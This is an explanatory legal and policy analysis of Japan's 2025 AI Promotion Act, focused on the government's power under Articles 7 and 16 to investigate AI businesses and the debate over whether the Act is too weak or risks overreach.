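# Japan's 2025 AI Promotion Act: the dispute over the state's power to investigate and guide AI businesses

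## What can the government do under the Act, and what must businesses do?

The AI Promotion Act (AI推進法), Act No. 53 of 2025, is Japan's first law devoted to artificial intelligence. Its full title describes it as a law to promote the research, development and use of AI-related technology, and Japanese officials usually call it the AI Act (AI法). Most of its 28 articles set out how the state will promote AI by supporting research, sharing computing facilities, training people and drawing up a national plan. Articles 16 and 7 matter most for the relation between the state and business. Article 16 has the government look into cases in which AI has harmed people's rights, and then give guidance and advice. Article 7 requires businesses that use AI to cooperate with government measures, but they face no penalty if they refuse.

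The Cabinet Office's one-page summary of the bill, *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（AI法案）概要*, gives two reasons for proposing the law. The first is that Japan was behind in AI investment and use. Private investment in AI in 2023 was about $0.7 billion, twelfth in the world, compared with about $67 billion in the United States. Nine percent of individuals in Japan used generative AI, compared with 46% in the United States and 56% in China. The second is that the public was uneasy about AI. In a KPMG survey, only 13% of Japanese respondents thought that existing rules made AI safe to use, and 77% thought AI needed regulation.

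Officials saw public anxiety as a major reason why AI use had not spread in Japan, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称）内閣法制局御説明資料* (2025). These notes explained the draft article by article to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which vets government bills. The officials' view explains why a law about promoting AI includes provisions on harm.

A study group under the government's AI Strategy Council, which first met in August 2024, laid the groundwork for the Act. The council and the study group adopted their interim report, *中間とりまとめ* (2025), on 4 February 2025. The cabinet sent the bill to the Diet, Japan's parliament, on 28 February. The Diet passed it on 28 May, and it was promulgated on 4 June. Most of the Act took effect that day. According to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026), the chapters on the national AI plan and on the AI Strategy Headquarters, which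 is chaired by the prime minister and made up of all cabinet ministers, took effect on 1 September.

### Article 16, step by step

In Japanese Law Translation's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律* (2025), the official text with an English version, Article 16 is one long sentence. It breaks down into four steps:

1. The government collects information on trends in AI research, development and use, in Japan and abroad.
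2. It analyses cases in which AI research or use, for a wrongful purpose or by an inappropriate method, has infringed people's rights and interests.
3. It studies countermeasures on the basis of that analysis.
4. On the strength of the results, it gives guidance, advice and information, or takes "other necessary measures".

As a first step, the Cabinet Office had in mind sending questionnaires to public bodies and businesses. Officials also gave examples of wrongful purposes and inappropriate methods, which included carelessness as well as crime. A person who trains a model on data about writing computer viruses, so that amateurs can produce malware, is developing AI for a wrongful purpose. A developer who knowingly trains a model on a pirate site, and does nothing to stop it from producing lookalikes of existing works, is using an inappropriate method. So is an employee who types customers'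 personal data into an AI service without knowing who will receive it.

The second step became narrower during drafting. In November 2024, officials planned to investigate both infringements and the danger of infringements, according to an earlier set of notes for the Bureau, the Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称）内閣法制局御説明資料* (2024). The study group also wanted the government to act when a serious problem looked highly likely. Article 16 as enacted mentions only cases in which an infringement "has occurred" (生じた). It probably still covers feared harm, because the same sentence also includes "other" research and study that helps to promote AI. The Japanese connective その他の conventionally marks the items before it as examples of the category after it, so the list is not exhaustive.

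The same connective introduces the "other necessary measures" in the fourth step. Officials expected these to include public warnings, new policies and revisions of existing rules. Fukuoka (2025), a lawyer who sat on the study group, went further in *AI新法を読み解く*, a commentary on the bill, and thought the government could use the article to publish the name of a business connected with a harmful case. The phrase is a weak basis for coercion, though. The study group had written that regulation affecting people's rights and interests needs to be clear, and no article in the Act gives a "measure" the force of an order.

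The government can clearly give administrative guidance (行政指導), meaning requests, advice or recommendations from a Japanese agency that are not legally binding. It can give this guidance to research institutions, AI businesses and "other persons", a category that covers everyone else. The article does not designate a regulator. It assigns all the work to the national government (国), so any ministry could in principle do it, with the Cabinet Office handling the affairs of the Headquarters.

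### Who must cooperate, and who need only try

Article 7 defines an AI business (活用事業者, "utilization business operator" in the official translation) as anyone who intends to develop or provide products or services that use AI, or to use AI in business in some other way. Officials chose "intends to" because they saw no need to separate existing users from future ones. A restaurant that plans to put a chatbot on its booking page is therefore an AI business, as is the chatbot's developer.

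The definition has no territorial limit either. The study group had recommended rules that clearly cover foreign businesses, which supply much of the generative AI that people in Japan use. The Act never mentions foreign businesses and covers them only through the general word for "person" (者).

Article 7 puts two duties on these businesses. They are to endeavour to make their operations more efficient and to create new industries through active use of AI. And they must cooperate with measures of the national and local governments. The second is the duty to cooperate (協力義務), and its verb is stronger than the one for anybody else outside government:

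| Addressee | Provision | Japanese verb | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research institutions | Article 6 | 協力するよう努めるものとする | shall endeavour to cooperate |
| AI businesses | Article 7 | 協力しなければならない | must cooperate |
| Citizens | Article 8 | 協力するよう努めるものとする | shall endeavour to cooperate |

A university that tries to help and fails has done what Article 6 requires. Businesses have a stricter duty, because しなければならない ("must") is the ordinary wording for a legal obligation in Japanese statutes, and a business that flatly refuses to cooperate is in breach of it. However, the Act attaches no consequence to the breach. It also doesn't specify how much information a business must give, how quickly, or whether it may withhold trade secrets.

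Fukuoka concluded that the cooperation duties remain matters of principle because there is no penalty for breaching them. The commentary wrongly says that citizens, like businesses, "must" cooperate, when Article 8 only requires citizens to endeavour to do so.

Research institutions and businesses overlap more than the table suggests. A university that uses AI to look for new drugs could count as both. The Cabinet Office recognized this in November 2024 and deliberately left research institutions in the definition of AI business because it considered the distinction relative. The enacted text has no rule for which verb applies to an institution that is both.

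Businesses' duty to cooperate under Article 7 is not limited to investigations under Article 16. It applies to measures that the national government implements under Article 4 and local governments implement under Article 5, and Article 4 covers every measure for promoting AI research and use. This wording covers an inquiry into a deepfake service and, on its face, a prefecture's programme to get local firms using AI.

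### Guidelines, requests and review

Under Article 13, the government prepares guidelines in line with international norms. Officials mainly had in mind the Hiroshima AI Process, the principles and code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 countries agreed in 2023 under Japan's chairmanship. They told the Bureau that the guidelines would not be binding, and that this was not a problem because the international norms do not require states to compel anyone. Such guidelines are soft law, which means rules that steer conduct without legal penalties for ignoring them.

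The AI Strategy Headquarters adopted the guidelines on 19 December 2025. One Asia Lawyers considers Article 7 to be, in substance, the only clause of the Act aimed at companies. It still warns clients not to conclude that they need do nothing, because the guidelines cover what the statute leaves open. The guidelines have no legal force of their own, but if issuing them is a government "measure", AI businesses have a statutory duty under Article 7 to cooperate with it, which gives the guidelines a little legal force. Nobody can fine a business for disregarding them, but a business that does so may find it harder to claim that it is cooperating.

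Article 25 separately lets the Headquarters request materials, opinions and explanations from ministries, local governments and public corporations. When it finds this particularly necessary, it may also ask anyone else for cooperation under the article's second paragraph, which replaces the verb 求める (request) with the softer 依頼する (ask). The Cabinet Office intended the second paragraph for uses such as hearings with outside experts, which are milder than demanding documents from AI companies. It showed the Bureau that the wording follows the Intellectual Property Basic Act of 2002.

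A supplementary provision requires the government to review how the Act is working, in light of international trends and social and economic change, and to take whatever measures it finds necessary. The provision sets no deadline, which Fukuoka contrasts with the personal information law's review every three years. Officials meant the clause for risks that were not yet visible in 2025, and said explicitly that responses could include new legislation. In July 2026 the cabinet committed to an "active and constant" review of AI rules, including the Act, and by November it was planning orders and penalties.

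### What the Act leaves out, and why

Several tools that Japanese regulators have under other laws are missing:

- a duty on businesses to file reports or hand over documents on demand;
- a power for officials to enter premises and inspect systems or records;
- a power to order a business to correct, suspend or withdraw an AI service;
- fines or any other penalty.

The omission was deliberate. In its interim report, the study group compared penalties with soft law. It found that penalties make rules effective but can hold back the field they cover, and that such rules are inflexible because legislators need time to define them clearly. Soft law adapts quickly and does less harm to innovation, but it depends on businesses choosing to follow it. The group concluded that the government should respect business autonomy and regulate by law only where voluntary effort could not be expected to work.

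It also thought that existing law already covered a lot. Prosecutors had used ordinary criminal law against people who pasted celebrities' faces into sexual videos, wrote a computer virus with generative AI, or invented a female character to swindle money. The report goes through a long list of AI risks and identifies statutes that apply to all but one, the risk that humans lose control of an AI with general, human-level abilities. Fukuoka therefore argues that penalties for medical AI belong under the pharmaceutical and medical device law, and those for self-driving cars under the road vehicle law, because a single penal code for every use of AI would fit none of them well. This is sensible as long as the sectoral laws keep up, and Fukuoka concedes that some had not.

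The study group saw a middle course between penal law and soft law, and the Act follows it. The group argued that a statutory duty disciplines businesses and has some effect even without penalties. This argument relies heavily on the premise that companies in Japan are unusually conscientious about obeying the law, which also supports the worry that strict rules would make them overcautious. But the premise is about Japanese companies, and foreign companies supply much of the generative AI in question. For those, the group suggested going through a Japanese branch or representative, where one exists.

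Although businesses were to cooperate voluntarily, the study group concluded that the government should have a legal basis for asking domestic and foreign businesses for information. Individual agencies were already acting in their own fields; the Personal Information Protection Commission, for instance, had issued a warning about generative AI in June 2023. The group wanted the government to have an overview across fields and to establish the facts when AI caused serious harm, and it concluded that neither was possible without information from businesses. It added the conditions that officials seeking cooperation should observe due process and fundamental rights, especially privacy, and that the system should restrain arbitrary uses of power and avoid a chilling effect on business. Neither Article 7 nor Article 16 contains any of these conditions.

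The "must" in Article 7 was added late in the drafting. In its notes of November 2024, the Cabinet Office described the responsibility of businesses only as using AI to improve their work and create new industries. By January 2025 the draft included the duty to cooperate, which officials justified by the role of businesses as the link between research and society. When the Bureau asked them to explain the wording, they replied in the Cabinet Office's *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律案（仮称）ご指摘事項とその対応について* (2025), dated 20 January, that improper use of AI can encourage crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement. They reasoned that because AI businesses expect to profit from a technology that carries this danger, those businesses may bear a responsibility to cooperate with measures that keep its use proper.

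The Bureau's questions led to changes elsewhere in the draft. A promise that Japan would "play a leading role" in international cooperation became a promise to endeavour to do so, after the Bureau pointed out that leadership also depends on other countries. The "must" in Article 7 stayed, but the justification for it is narrower than the article. It supports a duty to help with measures against misuse, such as an investigation into a harmful case, but not a duty to cooperate with every national or local measure to promote AI, which the article literally requires.

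## Why did critics call the Act toothless, and what did the government answer?

Critics called the Act toothless because it requires businesses to cooperate but gives the government no way to make them. Some of the law's supporters shared this concern. While considering the bill in spring 2025, the Cabinet Committees of both houses of the Diet asked the government to study "effective measures" (実効性ある措置) against businesses that ignore its guidance. A year later, a panel of the Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), the main governing party, urged the government to consider penalties. The government and its advisers had relied on existing laws to punish serious harm and expected most companies to cooperate. They also feared that strict rules would slow AI down, and they left room to revise the Act later.

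### How the parties voted

Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba's government needed opposition votes in the lower house because the LDP and its partner Komeito had lost their majority there in October 2024. According to Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Shiokawa calls for banning military use of AI* (2025), two opposition parties, the Constitutional Democratic Party and Nippon Ishin no Kai, joined the LDP and Komeito in voting for the bill in the lower house Cabinet Committee. The Japanese Communist Party and Reiwa Shinsengumi, a small left-wing party, voted against it. Both parties opposed the bill again when the upper house passed it on 28 May, according to Japan Press Weekly's *JCP Inoue calls for ban on military use of AI* (2025).

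Japan Press Weekly dates the lower house committee's vote on the bill to 18 April, but the Cabinet Office's copy of the resolution that the committee attached to the bill is dated 24 April. 18 April is the better date, because Japan Press Weekly published its report of the vote on 20 April. Diet committees normally adopt such resolutions straight after voting on a bill, so 24 April may be the date of the plenary vote that followed.

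The Communist Party reportedly objected to the bill over weapons. In the lower house committee, Tetsuya Shiokawa cited the bill's principle that AI is important for national security, and a December 2023 agreement between Japan and the United States to jointly research AI for drones that fly alongside fighter jets. Minoru Kiuchi, the science and technology minister, replied that the government did not intend to develop fully autonomous lethal weapons. Shiokawa wanted the government to renounce every military use of AI. On 27 May, Satoshi Inoue demanded in the upper house committee that the bill itself ban military use.

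Japan Press Weekly's reports are short and cover the Communist Party's campaigns, so the two members may also have asked about enforcement. But the reports do not show that the Communists voted as they did because they wanted penalties, and they do not explain Reiwa's votes.

The Constitutional Democratic Party, the largest opposition party, voted for the bill but considered its response to risk inadequate. In its report on the year's Diet work, *国会レポート2025* (2025), the party complained among other things that the bill did not state a principle of human-centred AI or mention measures against deepfake pornography, including child pornography. The party addressed these gaps through supplementary resolutions.

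The party was willing to support the law without stronger enforcement powers. Its account of the AI bill mentions no amendment and does not list the lack of penalties among the bill's faults. The party could have tried for more, since it proposed 24 amendments to government bills in the same session and ten of them passed. One of the ten put a one-year limit on the secrecy orders that criminal investigators can attach to a demand for electronic data.

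### What the two committees asked for

A supplementary resolution (附帯決議) is a statement by a Diet committee on how the government should apply a law. It does not bind the government. Both committees adopted long ones, and the Cabinet Office's text of the upper house resolution shows that the second committee went further on enforcement:

| Subject | Lower house committee | Upper house committee |
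|---|---|---|
| Businesses that ignore guidance or advice | Study effective measures where a serious risk may arise, and act on the result | Study effective measures, with no condition of serious risk, and act on the result |
| Overseas businesses | No enforcement request | Strengthen international cooperation and study effective measures |
| Detecting harm | No specific request | Collect information quickly from businesses and users, and detect accidents and possible accidents early |
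| Burden on businesses | Protect trade secrets and avoid excessive demands for disclosure | The same |
| Sexual deepfakes | Enforce existing laws strictly, protect victims and step up removal requests to site operators | The same, plus less burden on victims who file criminal complaints, and public education |
| New risks that existing laws and guidelines cannot handle | Consider regulation graded by risk | The same |

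Neither committee defined an effective measure. In discussing such measures, the resolutions do not mention fines, binding orders or publishing company names, and they set no deadline. The government could have studied the question for years, and done little else, without contradicting them.

The committees attached a condition to only one of their two requests for tougher rules. They wanted the government to consider regulation graded by risk once a new risk had appeared and existing laws and guidelines had proved inadequate to handle it. Their request for a study of businesses that ignore guidance had no such condition, so the government could not dismiss it by arguing that existing laws were sufficient.

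Article 16 mentions only infringements that have occurred, but the upper house committee wanted officials to detect possible accidents early and prepare countermeasures. That requires a standing system for sharing information with AI businesses and users. But the committee's resolution could not give officials a new way to get information from an unwilling company.

Both committees called for "constant review" (不断の見直し) of the Act, the national AI plan and the guidelines. The cabinet used the same phrase in its July 2026 review commitment, which One Asia Lawyers traces to the second national AI plan.

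### How far the government's answers went

The government's main answer to the lack of penalties was that the Act works alongside existing laws. The Cabinet Office's summary of the enacted law describes it as an addition to the Penal Code and industry-specific laws, needed to deal with risks while promoting innovation. On this view, a person who uses AI to commit fraud can still be punished under the Penal Code. The study group that prepared the law had found that existing statutes covered nearly every risk it listed.

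That is a good answer to the complaint that AI-related harm would go unpunished, but a much weaker one to the complaint about businesses that refuse to cooperate. A criminal law against sexual deepfakes may punish the person who makes one, but it doesn't require the software company to explain to the Cabinet Office why its software produced the deepfake. The study group had considered information from businesses indispensable, yet the Act gives the government only weak tools for obtaining it.

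The LDP panel on AI and Web3 made this complaint in April 2026, according to an Asia Today dispatch in the Miami Herald that cited Japanese media. The panel argued that without penalties the government had limited ability to make uncooperative operators respond to requests for reports or information. It recommended that the government study penalties for businesses that ignore such requests and act more firmly against operators whose services repeatedly generate material that infringes copyright. The LDP had backed the bill a year earlier, so hostility to the law doesn't explain the panel's criticism.

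Reliance on existing criminal law also puts a burden on victims. Japanese prosecutors can bring some charges, including defamation, only if the victim files a complaint. The upper house committee evidently had this difficulty in mind when it asked the government to lighten the burden of filing complaints in deepfake cases. An administrative inquiry under Article 16 needs no complaint from the victim, so it could help when a victim is afraid to come forward or does not know who made the image.

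The worry about innovation applies more to some penalties than others. If the government could fine a developer whenever its model produced a harmful output, the developer might keep the model off the Japanese market or remove useful functions. A fine for ignoring a questionnaire would not restrict what a company may build. Answering would still take staff time, and a badly drafted question could expose trade secrets, so both committees wanted limits on disclosure. But the law could reduce these burdens by limiting what officials may ask, while still requiring companies to answer.

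The committees supported the government's general approach to innovation and told it to weigh the benefits of wider AI use as well as minimize the risks. The Cabinet Office presented the Act as a way to make Japan the easiest country in which to develop and use AI. The disagreement was about how to treat businesses that would not follow voluntary rules.

A voluntary system can work well for companies that are willing to cooperate. The committees wanted the government to use reports that businesses file under the Hiroshima AI Process, as far as possible, to meet reporting duties under existing Japanese laws, so that businesses do not report the same thing twice. The upper house committee also asked the government to encourage transparency and measures against inappropriate outputs, and to spread examples of good practice. A company that files no report and has no interest in good practice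 loses little by not taking part.

Such a company is harder to influence if it is also foreign. The lower house committee called for more research and data to support domestic services built on Japanese-language models. This might eventually reduce dependence on foreign providers, but it gives officials no power over a foreign service that is causing harm now. The upper house committee's request for international cooperation is more relevant to that problem, but its success depends on other governments' willingness to help.

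The government's remaining answer was that it could revise the law. Critics in 2025 had little reason to find this reassuring, because the review had no deadline. The government's position looks stronger now, because it did return to the question within 18 months.

### Can the government name a company?

Some accounts present publicity as a substitute for fines. TechRound, a British technology news site, wrote that when AI causes harm, ministries can open an inquiry, ask developers for technical records and publish the company's name. It described this as parliament choosing reputational pressure over extra fines.

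The Act contains no article on publishing names. Fukuoka's view that the government could publish them rests on the phrase "other necessary measures" in Article 16. TechRound presents this reading of an open-ended phrase as an express power.

The wording of Article 16 supports some kinds of naming better than others. If a chatbot is leaking what users type into it, a useful warning has to identify the chatbot. Such a warning fits both "provision of information" and "other necessary measures", because the government would be passing on the result of an investigation so that people could protect themselves.

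Naming a company because it refused to answer a questionnaire is harder to justify from the Act's text. The purpose would be to pressure the company, and users might learn nothing about whether its product was dangerous. Refusing would breach the Act's duty to cooperate, but no provision makes publicity the consequence. The committees' request for a study of effective measures also suggests that the Diet had not already settled on naming as the sanction. If it had, at least one committee would probably have mentioned it.

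### A provider that does not reply

A hypothetical case shows how far these powers reach. A company with no office in Japan runs a chatbot that can edit photographs. Japanese teenagers use it to turn pictures of classmates into sexual images. The Cabinet Office sends the company a questionnaire about how many such images the chatbot has produced, what filters it has and when they last changed, but the company does not reply.

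The government is entitled to investigate. The company offers an AI service, and the Act's definition of an AI business has no territorial limit. The images infringe the rights of real people, and the teenagers are using AI for a wrongful purpose. If the company knows about the images and does nothing, that probably also counts as an inappropriate method. The company also breaches Article 7 by staying silent.

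Officials can write to the company again, explain the duty and ask its home government to help. They cannot inspect its systems, fine it for the delay or order it to produce documents. If the company had a Tokyo office, officials could meet its staff there, but the Act would give them no additional powers over that office.

Officials can gather accounts from victims, schools and users, and can examine the chatbot as any customer could. The upper house committee's request to collect information from users quickly makes most sense in a case like this. Such outside evidence may be enough to establish that the chatbot makes sexual images of real children, but it is unlikely to show how many it has made or whether the company weakened a filter the week before.

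The government can then issue guidance that advises the company to block the requests and suggests safeguards, but the company may disregard it. Refusing to answer the questionnaire also helps the company, because Article 16 bases guidance on the results of the investigation. If officials don't know how the filter failed, they can ask the company to stop the images but will struggle to recommend a specific fix.

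The government can then warn the public about the chatbot by name. This could work on a company that sells to schools or large employers, but it may have little effect on a service that attracts customers because it has few filters. A warning could even bring that service more customers.

The police can investigate the people who made or shared the images if their conduct is a crime. Investigators have compulsory powers that the Cabinet Office lacks under the AI Promotion Act. According to the Constitutional Democratic Party, in the same session the Diet passed a criminal procedure law that created orders requiring communications businesses to provide electronic data. These orders are for criminal investigations, and using one against a company with no presence in Japan would probably require foreign help. Officials can also ask website operators to remove the images, and both committees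 wanted them to do this more often.

The AI Promotion Act does not let the government suspend the chatbot in Japan. If the company ignores the questionnaire, the advice and the publicity, the government has to find a violation of another law or ask the Diet for new powers.

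## Why did others see a risk of state overreach?

Critics who saw a risk of overreach objected that the Act puts few limits on what the government may ask of an AI business. A foreign chatbot company with no office in Japan can ignore the Cabinet Office, but a Tokyo company that sells to ministries and depends on its reputation may feel it has to comply, even if officials call their request voluntary. Only a few people made this argument in full. Companies worried mostly about trade secrets and paperwork, and many members of the public wanted stricter regulation.

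### The argument at its strongest

Businesses have a duty to cooperate with whatever measures national and local governments adopt to promote AI. Officials can adopt many of these measures without a vote in the Diet, so the government can expand this duty on its own authority.

A draft code on generative AI and intellectual property, released in December 2025, shows how this might happen. According to White & Case's *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law*, generative AI businesses would be expected to publish an overview of the types of data they train on. They would also have to tell a person with a possible legal claim whether they had used particular web pages. A business that does not follow one of the code's principles would have to explain why.

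The draft code on intellectual property and transparency in generative AI cites the intent of the AI Promotion Act but doesn't name an article as its basis. In *生成AIの適切な利活用等に向けた知的財産の保護及び透明性に関するプリンシプル・コード（仮称）（案）に対する提出意見案*, the Japan Association of New Economy (2026), a business federation, asked the government which article the code was based on and complained that the standard for an acceptable explanation was unclear. The legal basis matters because businesses have a statutory duty to cooperate with the code only if it is a "measure" under Article 4.

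The definition of AI is broad too. It covers technology that replaces human cognition, inference and judgment, as well as the information systems that use it. Examples in Cabinet Office officials' January 2025 notes included chip technology for faster training, data cleaning and digital watermarks. Fukuoka thought the definition hardly mattered in practice because the Act had no penalties, but publicity can harm a business even without a fine.

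Under the Act, no independent body decides when to investigate. Article 16 lets officials collect information on AI trends even when they suspect no wrongdoing, and it also allows "other necessary measures". The ministers who make up the AI Strategy Headquarters are responsible for both promoting AI and responding to harm. By contrast, the Personal Information Protection Commission, whose members must by law act independently, oversees personal data.

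A business may also have good reason to comply with a request it could refuse, because the government funds AI development and buys AI services. White & Case puts the government's draft AI budget for fiscal 2026 at 502.7 billion yen, with nearly 90% going to Japan's capacity to develop AI. If a developer refuses a ministry's request and later loses a grant, it will struggle to prove that the refusal was the cause.

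Japanese officials have misused "voluntary" requests before. In 1993 the Supreme Court held that Musashino, a city in Tokyo, had acted unlawfully by pressing a developer for a contribution towards schools. The contribution was nominally a gift, but the city had shown it would deny water to builders who ignored its guidelines.

### Who made the argument?

The best evidence comes from a public consultation that ran from 27 December 2024 to 23 January 2025. The Cabinet Office's summary, *「中間とりまとめ（案）」に対する意見募集結果* (2025), counts 4,557 comments, 4,217 from 1,868 individuals and 340 from 38 organisations, including Google, Amazon, Hitachi and SoftBank. They were commenting on the study group's draft report. The government had not yet published a bill, so none of them was criticizing the wording of Articles 7 and 16.

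One individual came closest to the overreach argument, warning that a government request can in practice compel an answer even when answering is voluntary. This person argued that officials should therefore check beforehand that each request has a legitimate purpose and is relevant, necessary and proportionate, and that a procedure should ensure they do.

Salesforce supported the draft report's position that the system should restrain arbitrary uses of government power. A financial data association wanted the government to specify the powers of its new AI policy headquarters before putting them into law. The association also asked officials to consider the social and economic effects on a business before issuing warnings or guidance.

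Most of the other companies and associations quoted on inquiries made narrower requests:

- Amazon wanted officials to tie each request to a specific risk and ask for the minimum they needed.
- Microsoft wanted any reporting duty to cover confirmed accidents only, and not potential ones or near misses.
- NTT Data wanted information-sharing to stay voluntary unless AI had caused a serious problem, such as a violation of people's rights, or was very likely to.
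- Yayoi, an accounting software company, accepted that the government should have investigative powers, but wanted it to save compulsory ones for cases with a grave and widespread effect on people's lives, safety or property.

These companies wanted to limit inquiries, but few opposed them altogether. Their views are also not a measure of public opinion. The summary listed only 25 of the 340 comments from organisations, about 7%, under government investigations into serious incidents. It listed another 46 under transparency, including most of the complaints about requests for information.

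Overreach was clearly not the public's main complaint. Of the 4,217 comments from individuals, 92 (about 2%) were about investigations, and some of these asked the government to do more. The summary's list of main opinions from individuals begins with a call for regulation backed by penalties. The summary does not show exactly how many people feared overreach, because the Cabinet Office edited the comments and did not count supporters of each view.

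The government's advisers discussed the results on 4 February 2025. According to the minutes, *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025), one member wanted the new headquarters to have the authority to gather information quickly. The member also wanted it to make decisions as openly as possible, with an independent body auditing sensitive matters such as trade secrets and national security. The Act does not provide for such an audit.

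There is less evidence that Diet members shared the concern. The two Cabinet Committees wanted limits on disclosure, so members took the burden on business seriously, but they also wanted firmer treatment of businesses that ignore guidance. The public objections of the Communists and the Constitutional Democrats were about other matters. Individual members may have questioned the breadth of Article 7 during the debates, but that breadth does not seem to have been any party's main objection.

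Lawyers mostly noted the Act's breadth without treating it as a danger. The full overreach argument therefore combines points from several groups, and most of the people who made them did not draw the whole conclusion.

### Does "cooperate" mean "comply"?

Legal commentaries disagree about whether Article 7 binds AI businesses. White & Case writes that they "must also comply with any policies" that national or local governments create under Articles 4 and 5. Hogan Lovells' *APAC AI Monitor* (2025) calls the responsibilities of businesses non-binding, "meaning that there are no penalties for non-compliance". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding Japan’s AI Promotion Act* describes a duty to "endeavor to cooperate", which it calls a non-binding obligation to make reasonable efforts.

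The Future of Privacy Forum misreads the Act, which uses that softer wording only for research institutions and citizens. The Forum says it worked from a machine translation, which may explain the mistake.

Hogan Lovells is right about penalties, but a business that refuses all cooperation still breaches Article 7. A company that takes "non-binding" as permission to refuse would be taking a risk, especially if it later has to explain its refusal to customers or to a ministry it wants to work with.

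White & Case, by contrast, overstates the duty to cooperate. A business can cooperate with an inquiry by answering questions and explaining its position, and still reject the advice that follows. Articles 4 and 5 make governments responsible for drawing up and carrying out measures, but do not empower them to issue binding rules. If businesses had to comply with every measure, even a guideline would have the force of law, which the drafters did not intend.

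Under the most plausible reading, a business must deal with the government in good faith but can decide whether to follow its guidance. It is still unclear how much information the business must provide to act in good faith.

### What the Administrative Procedure Act protects

Article 32 of Japan's Administrative Procedure Act of 1993 makes compliance with administrative guidance voluntary and forbids officials from treating people unfavourably for refusing. These rules apply when a national ministry uses Article 16 of the AI Promotion Act to advise a particular business to change its conduct.

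They do not apply to every stage of an Article 16 inquiry. Article 3 of the Administrative Procedure Act exempts guidance whose direct purpose is to collect information that officials need for their work. A questionnaire to an AI company about its filters or training data appears to fall within this exemption:

| Protection in the Administrative Procedure Act | Request for information | Guidance to change conduct |
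|---|---|---|
| Compliance is voluntary (Article 32) | No | Yes |
| Officials may not treat a party unfavourably for refusing (Article 32) | No | Yes |
| Officials may not force compliance by hinting at licensing powers that they cannot or do not intend to use (Article 34) | No | Yes |
| Officials must state the purpose, the content and who is responsible, and normally put this in writing on request (Article 35) | No | Yes |
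| The party may ask for the guidance to be stopped (Article 36-2) | No | Only in some cases |

Because of the exemption, a business cannot rely on Article 32 if officials treat it badly for leaving a questionnaire unanswered. It would have to rely on more general legal principles, such as equal treatment and the rule against abuse of power. Officials would still need a statutory power to compel answers.

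The Administrative Procedure Act's rules on guidance also do not cover guidance from local governments, even though the duty to cooperate extends to local measures. A business that objects to a prefecture's request therefore has to look for protection in local ordinances.

The right to have guidance stopped is narrow as well. It covers only guidance that has a basis in statute and is meant to correct a breach of law. Article 16 supplies the statutory basis, but much of the advice under it may concern lawful conduct. An image service cannot use this procedure if officials advise it to add a stronger filter that no law requires, though it may be able to if they tell it to stop infringing copyright. Even then, it would have to argue that the guidance did not meet Article 16's few conditions. A business also cannot use the procedure if officials heard its side before giving the guidance.

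The government would have only a weak argument that Article 7 overrides the principle that guidance is voluntary. The Administrative Procedure Act gives way to special rules in other laws, but Article 7 does not mention guidance or allow officials to treat a business unfavourably for rejecting it. The two laws are compatible if a business has to engage with officials but remains free to reject their advice.

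### Would naming break these rules?

In January 2025, before the bill went to the Diet, Jiji Press reported that the government planned to publish the names of malicious businesses and leave penalties out of the bill (cited in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *日本:国会提出予定のAI法案、人権侵害などに関わったAI事業者名を公表できるようにする方針*, 2025). Whether publishing a business's name is lawful depends largely on the purpose.

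A warning that protects users from a dangerous product is not a punishment for rejecting advice, even if the company did reject some.

If officials name a company to punish it for rejecting guidance, they probably breach Article 32, because bad publicity is a form of unfavourable treatment. Some other Japanese laws expressly allow such publicity, but the AI Promotion Act does not. The equal employment opportunity law, for example, lets the labour minister publicize an employer's failure to follow a formal recommendation.

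The AI Promotion Act gives the government little basis for publicly naming a company that ignores a questionnaire, but doing so probably doesn't breach Article 32 of the Administrative Procedure Act, which exempts information collection. Businesses therefore have the least protection when the government is collecting information, which is also when it most needs their cooperation.

Courts can order compensation when officials publicize an accusation carelessly. In 1996 the health ministry publicly linked radish sprouts to a mass food poisoning outbreak in Sakai before it had firm evidence. High courts in Tokyo and Osaka ordered the state to compensate growers, but not until 2003 and 2004. An AI start-up harmed by a mistaken warning might go out of business before a court compensated it.

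### Trade secrets

Trade secrets were the most concrete worry in the consultation. The electronics industry association JEITA pointed out that a secret loses much of its value once it leaks. The Business Software Alliance, an industry group, asked the government not to require disclosures that might expose intellectual property, private data or security weaknesses. SoftBank wanted recipients of such information to have proper systems for storing it.

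The government gave these organisations no specific assurance. It replied that it had noted their comments and expected them to inform future policy. The Diet committees' later requests for protection were not binding. One of the Act's principles even favours disclosure by calling for transparency in AI research and use. Officials' examples of transparency included telling the people concerned how a developer collects data.

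Other laws protect information after a business has handed it over, but they do not stop officials from asking for more than they need. National civil servants commit a crime if they leak official secrets. The law on access to government documents also generally exempts information that a business gave voluntarily on condition of confidentiality, if businesses normally keep such information private. A company therefore has reason to ask for that condition before it answers.

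### Why both criticisms can be right

The Act's effect depends on what a business stands to lose, so it can be too weak for some businesses and too vague for others. Suppose officials send the same broad questionnaire to a Japanese developer that wants a government grant and to a foreign deepfake service. The developer may hand over sensitive details that it could have withheld, while the deepfake service ignores the questionnaire. The inquiry then burdens the developer more, even though the developer probably needs less scrutiny.

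Stronger formal powers could give businesses more protection. A business can normally challenge a binding order in court, but it is much harder to sue over guidance, which in theory it was free to ignore. Officials generally have to let a business respond before ordering it to correct its conduct, and they must give reasons for the order. A law that required businesses to answer certain questions could also specify what officials may ask, when they may ask it and how they must protect the answers. But if the Diet added penalties without changing the present wording, businesses would face heavier consequences under a duty whose limits were still unclear.

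## How have the powers been used, and why does the government now want penalties?

Officials have mostly used the Act to ask companies questions, and some companies did not cooperate. A Cabinet Office working group noted this in a November 2026 plan to make some requests compulsory. The plan covers only providers of very capable AI and only the gravest dangers, such as cyberattacks and mass-casualty terrorism. Requests about copyright and sexual deepfakes, the subjects of the two best-known disputes so far, would stay voluntary.

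### Sora 2 and Grok

OpenAI released the video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, four weeks after the Act took full effect. Users soon posted clips with close copies of characters from Japanese anime and games. On 10 October Minoru Kiuchi, who had answered questions on the AI bill in the Diet, told reporters that the government had asked OpenAI not to do anything that might infringe copyright. The digital minister, Masaaki Taira, said he hoped the company would fix the problem voluntarily and suggested that the government could use the AI Promotion Act if it did not. The Act was therefore a fallback, and any ministry could have made the initial request without it.

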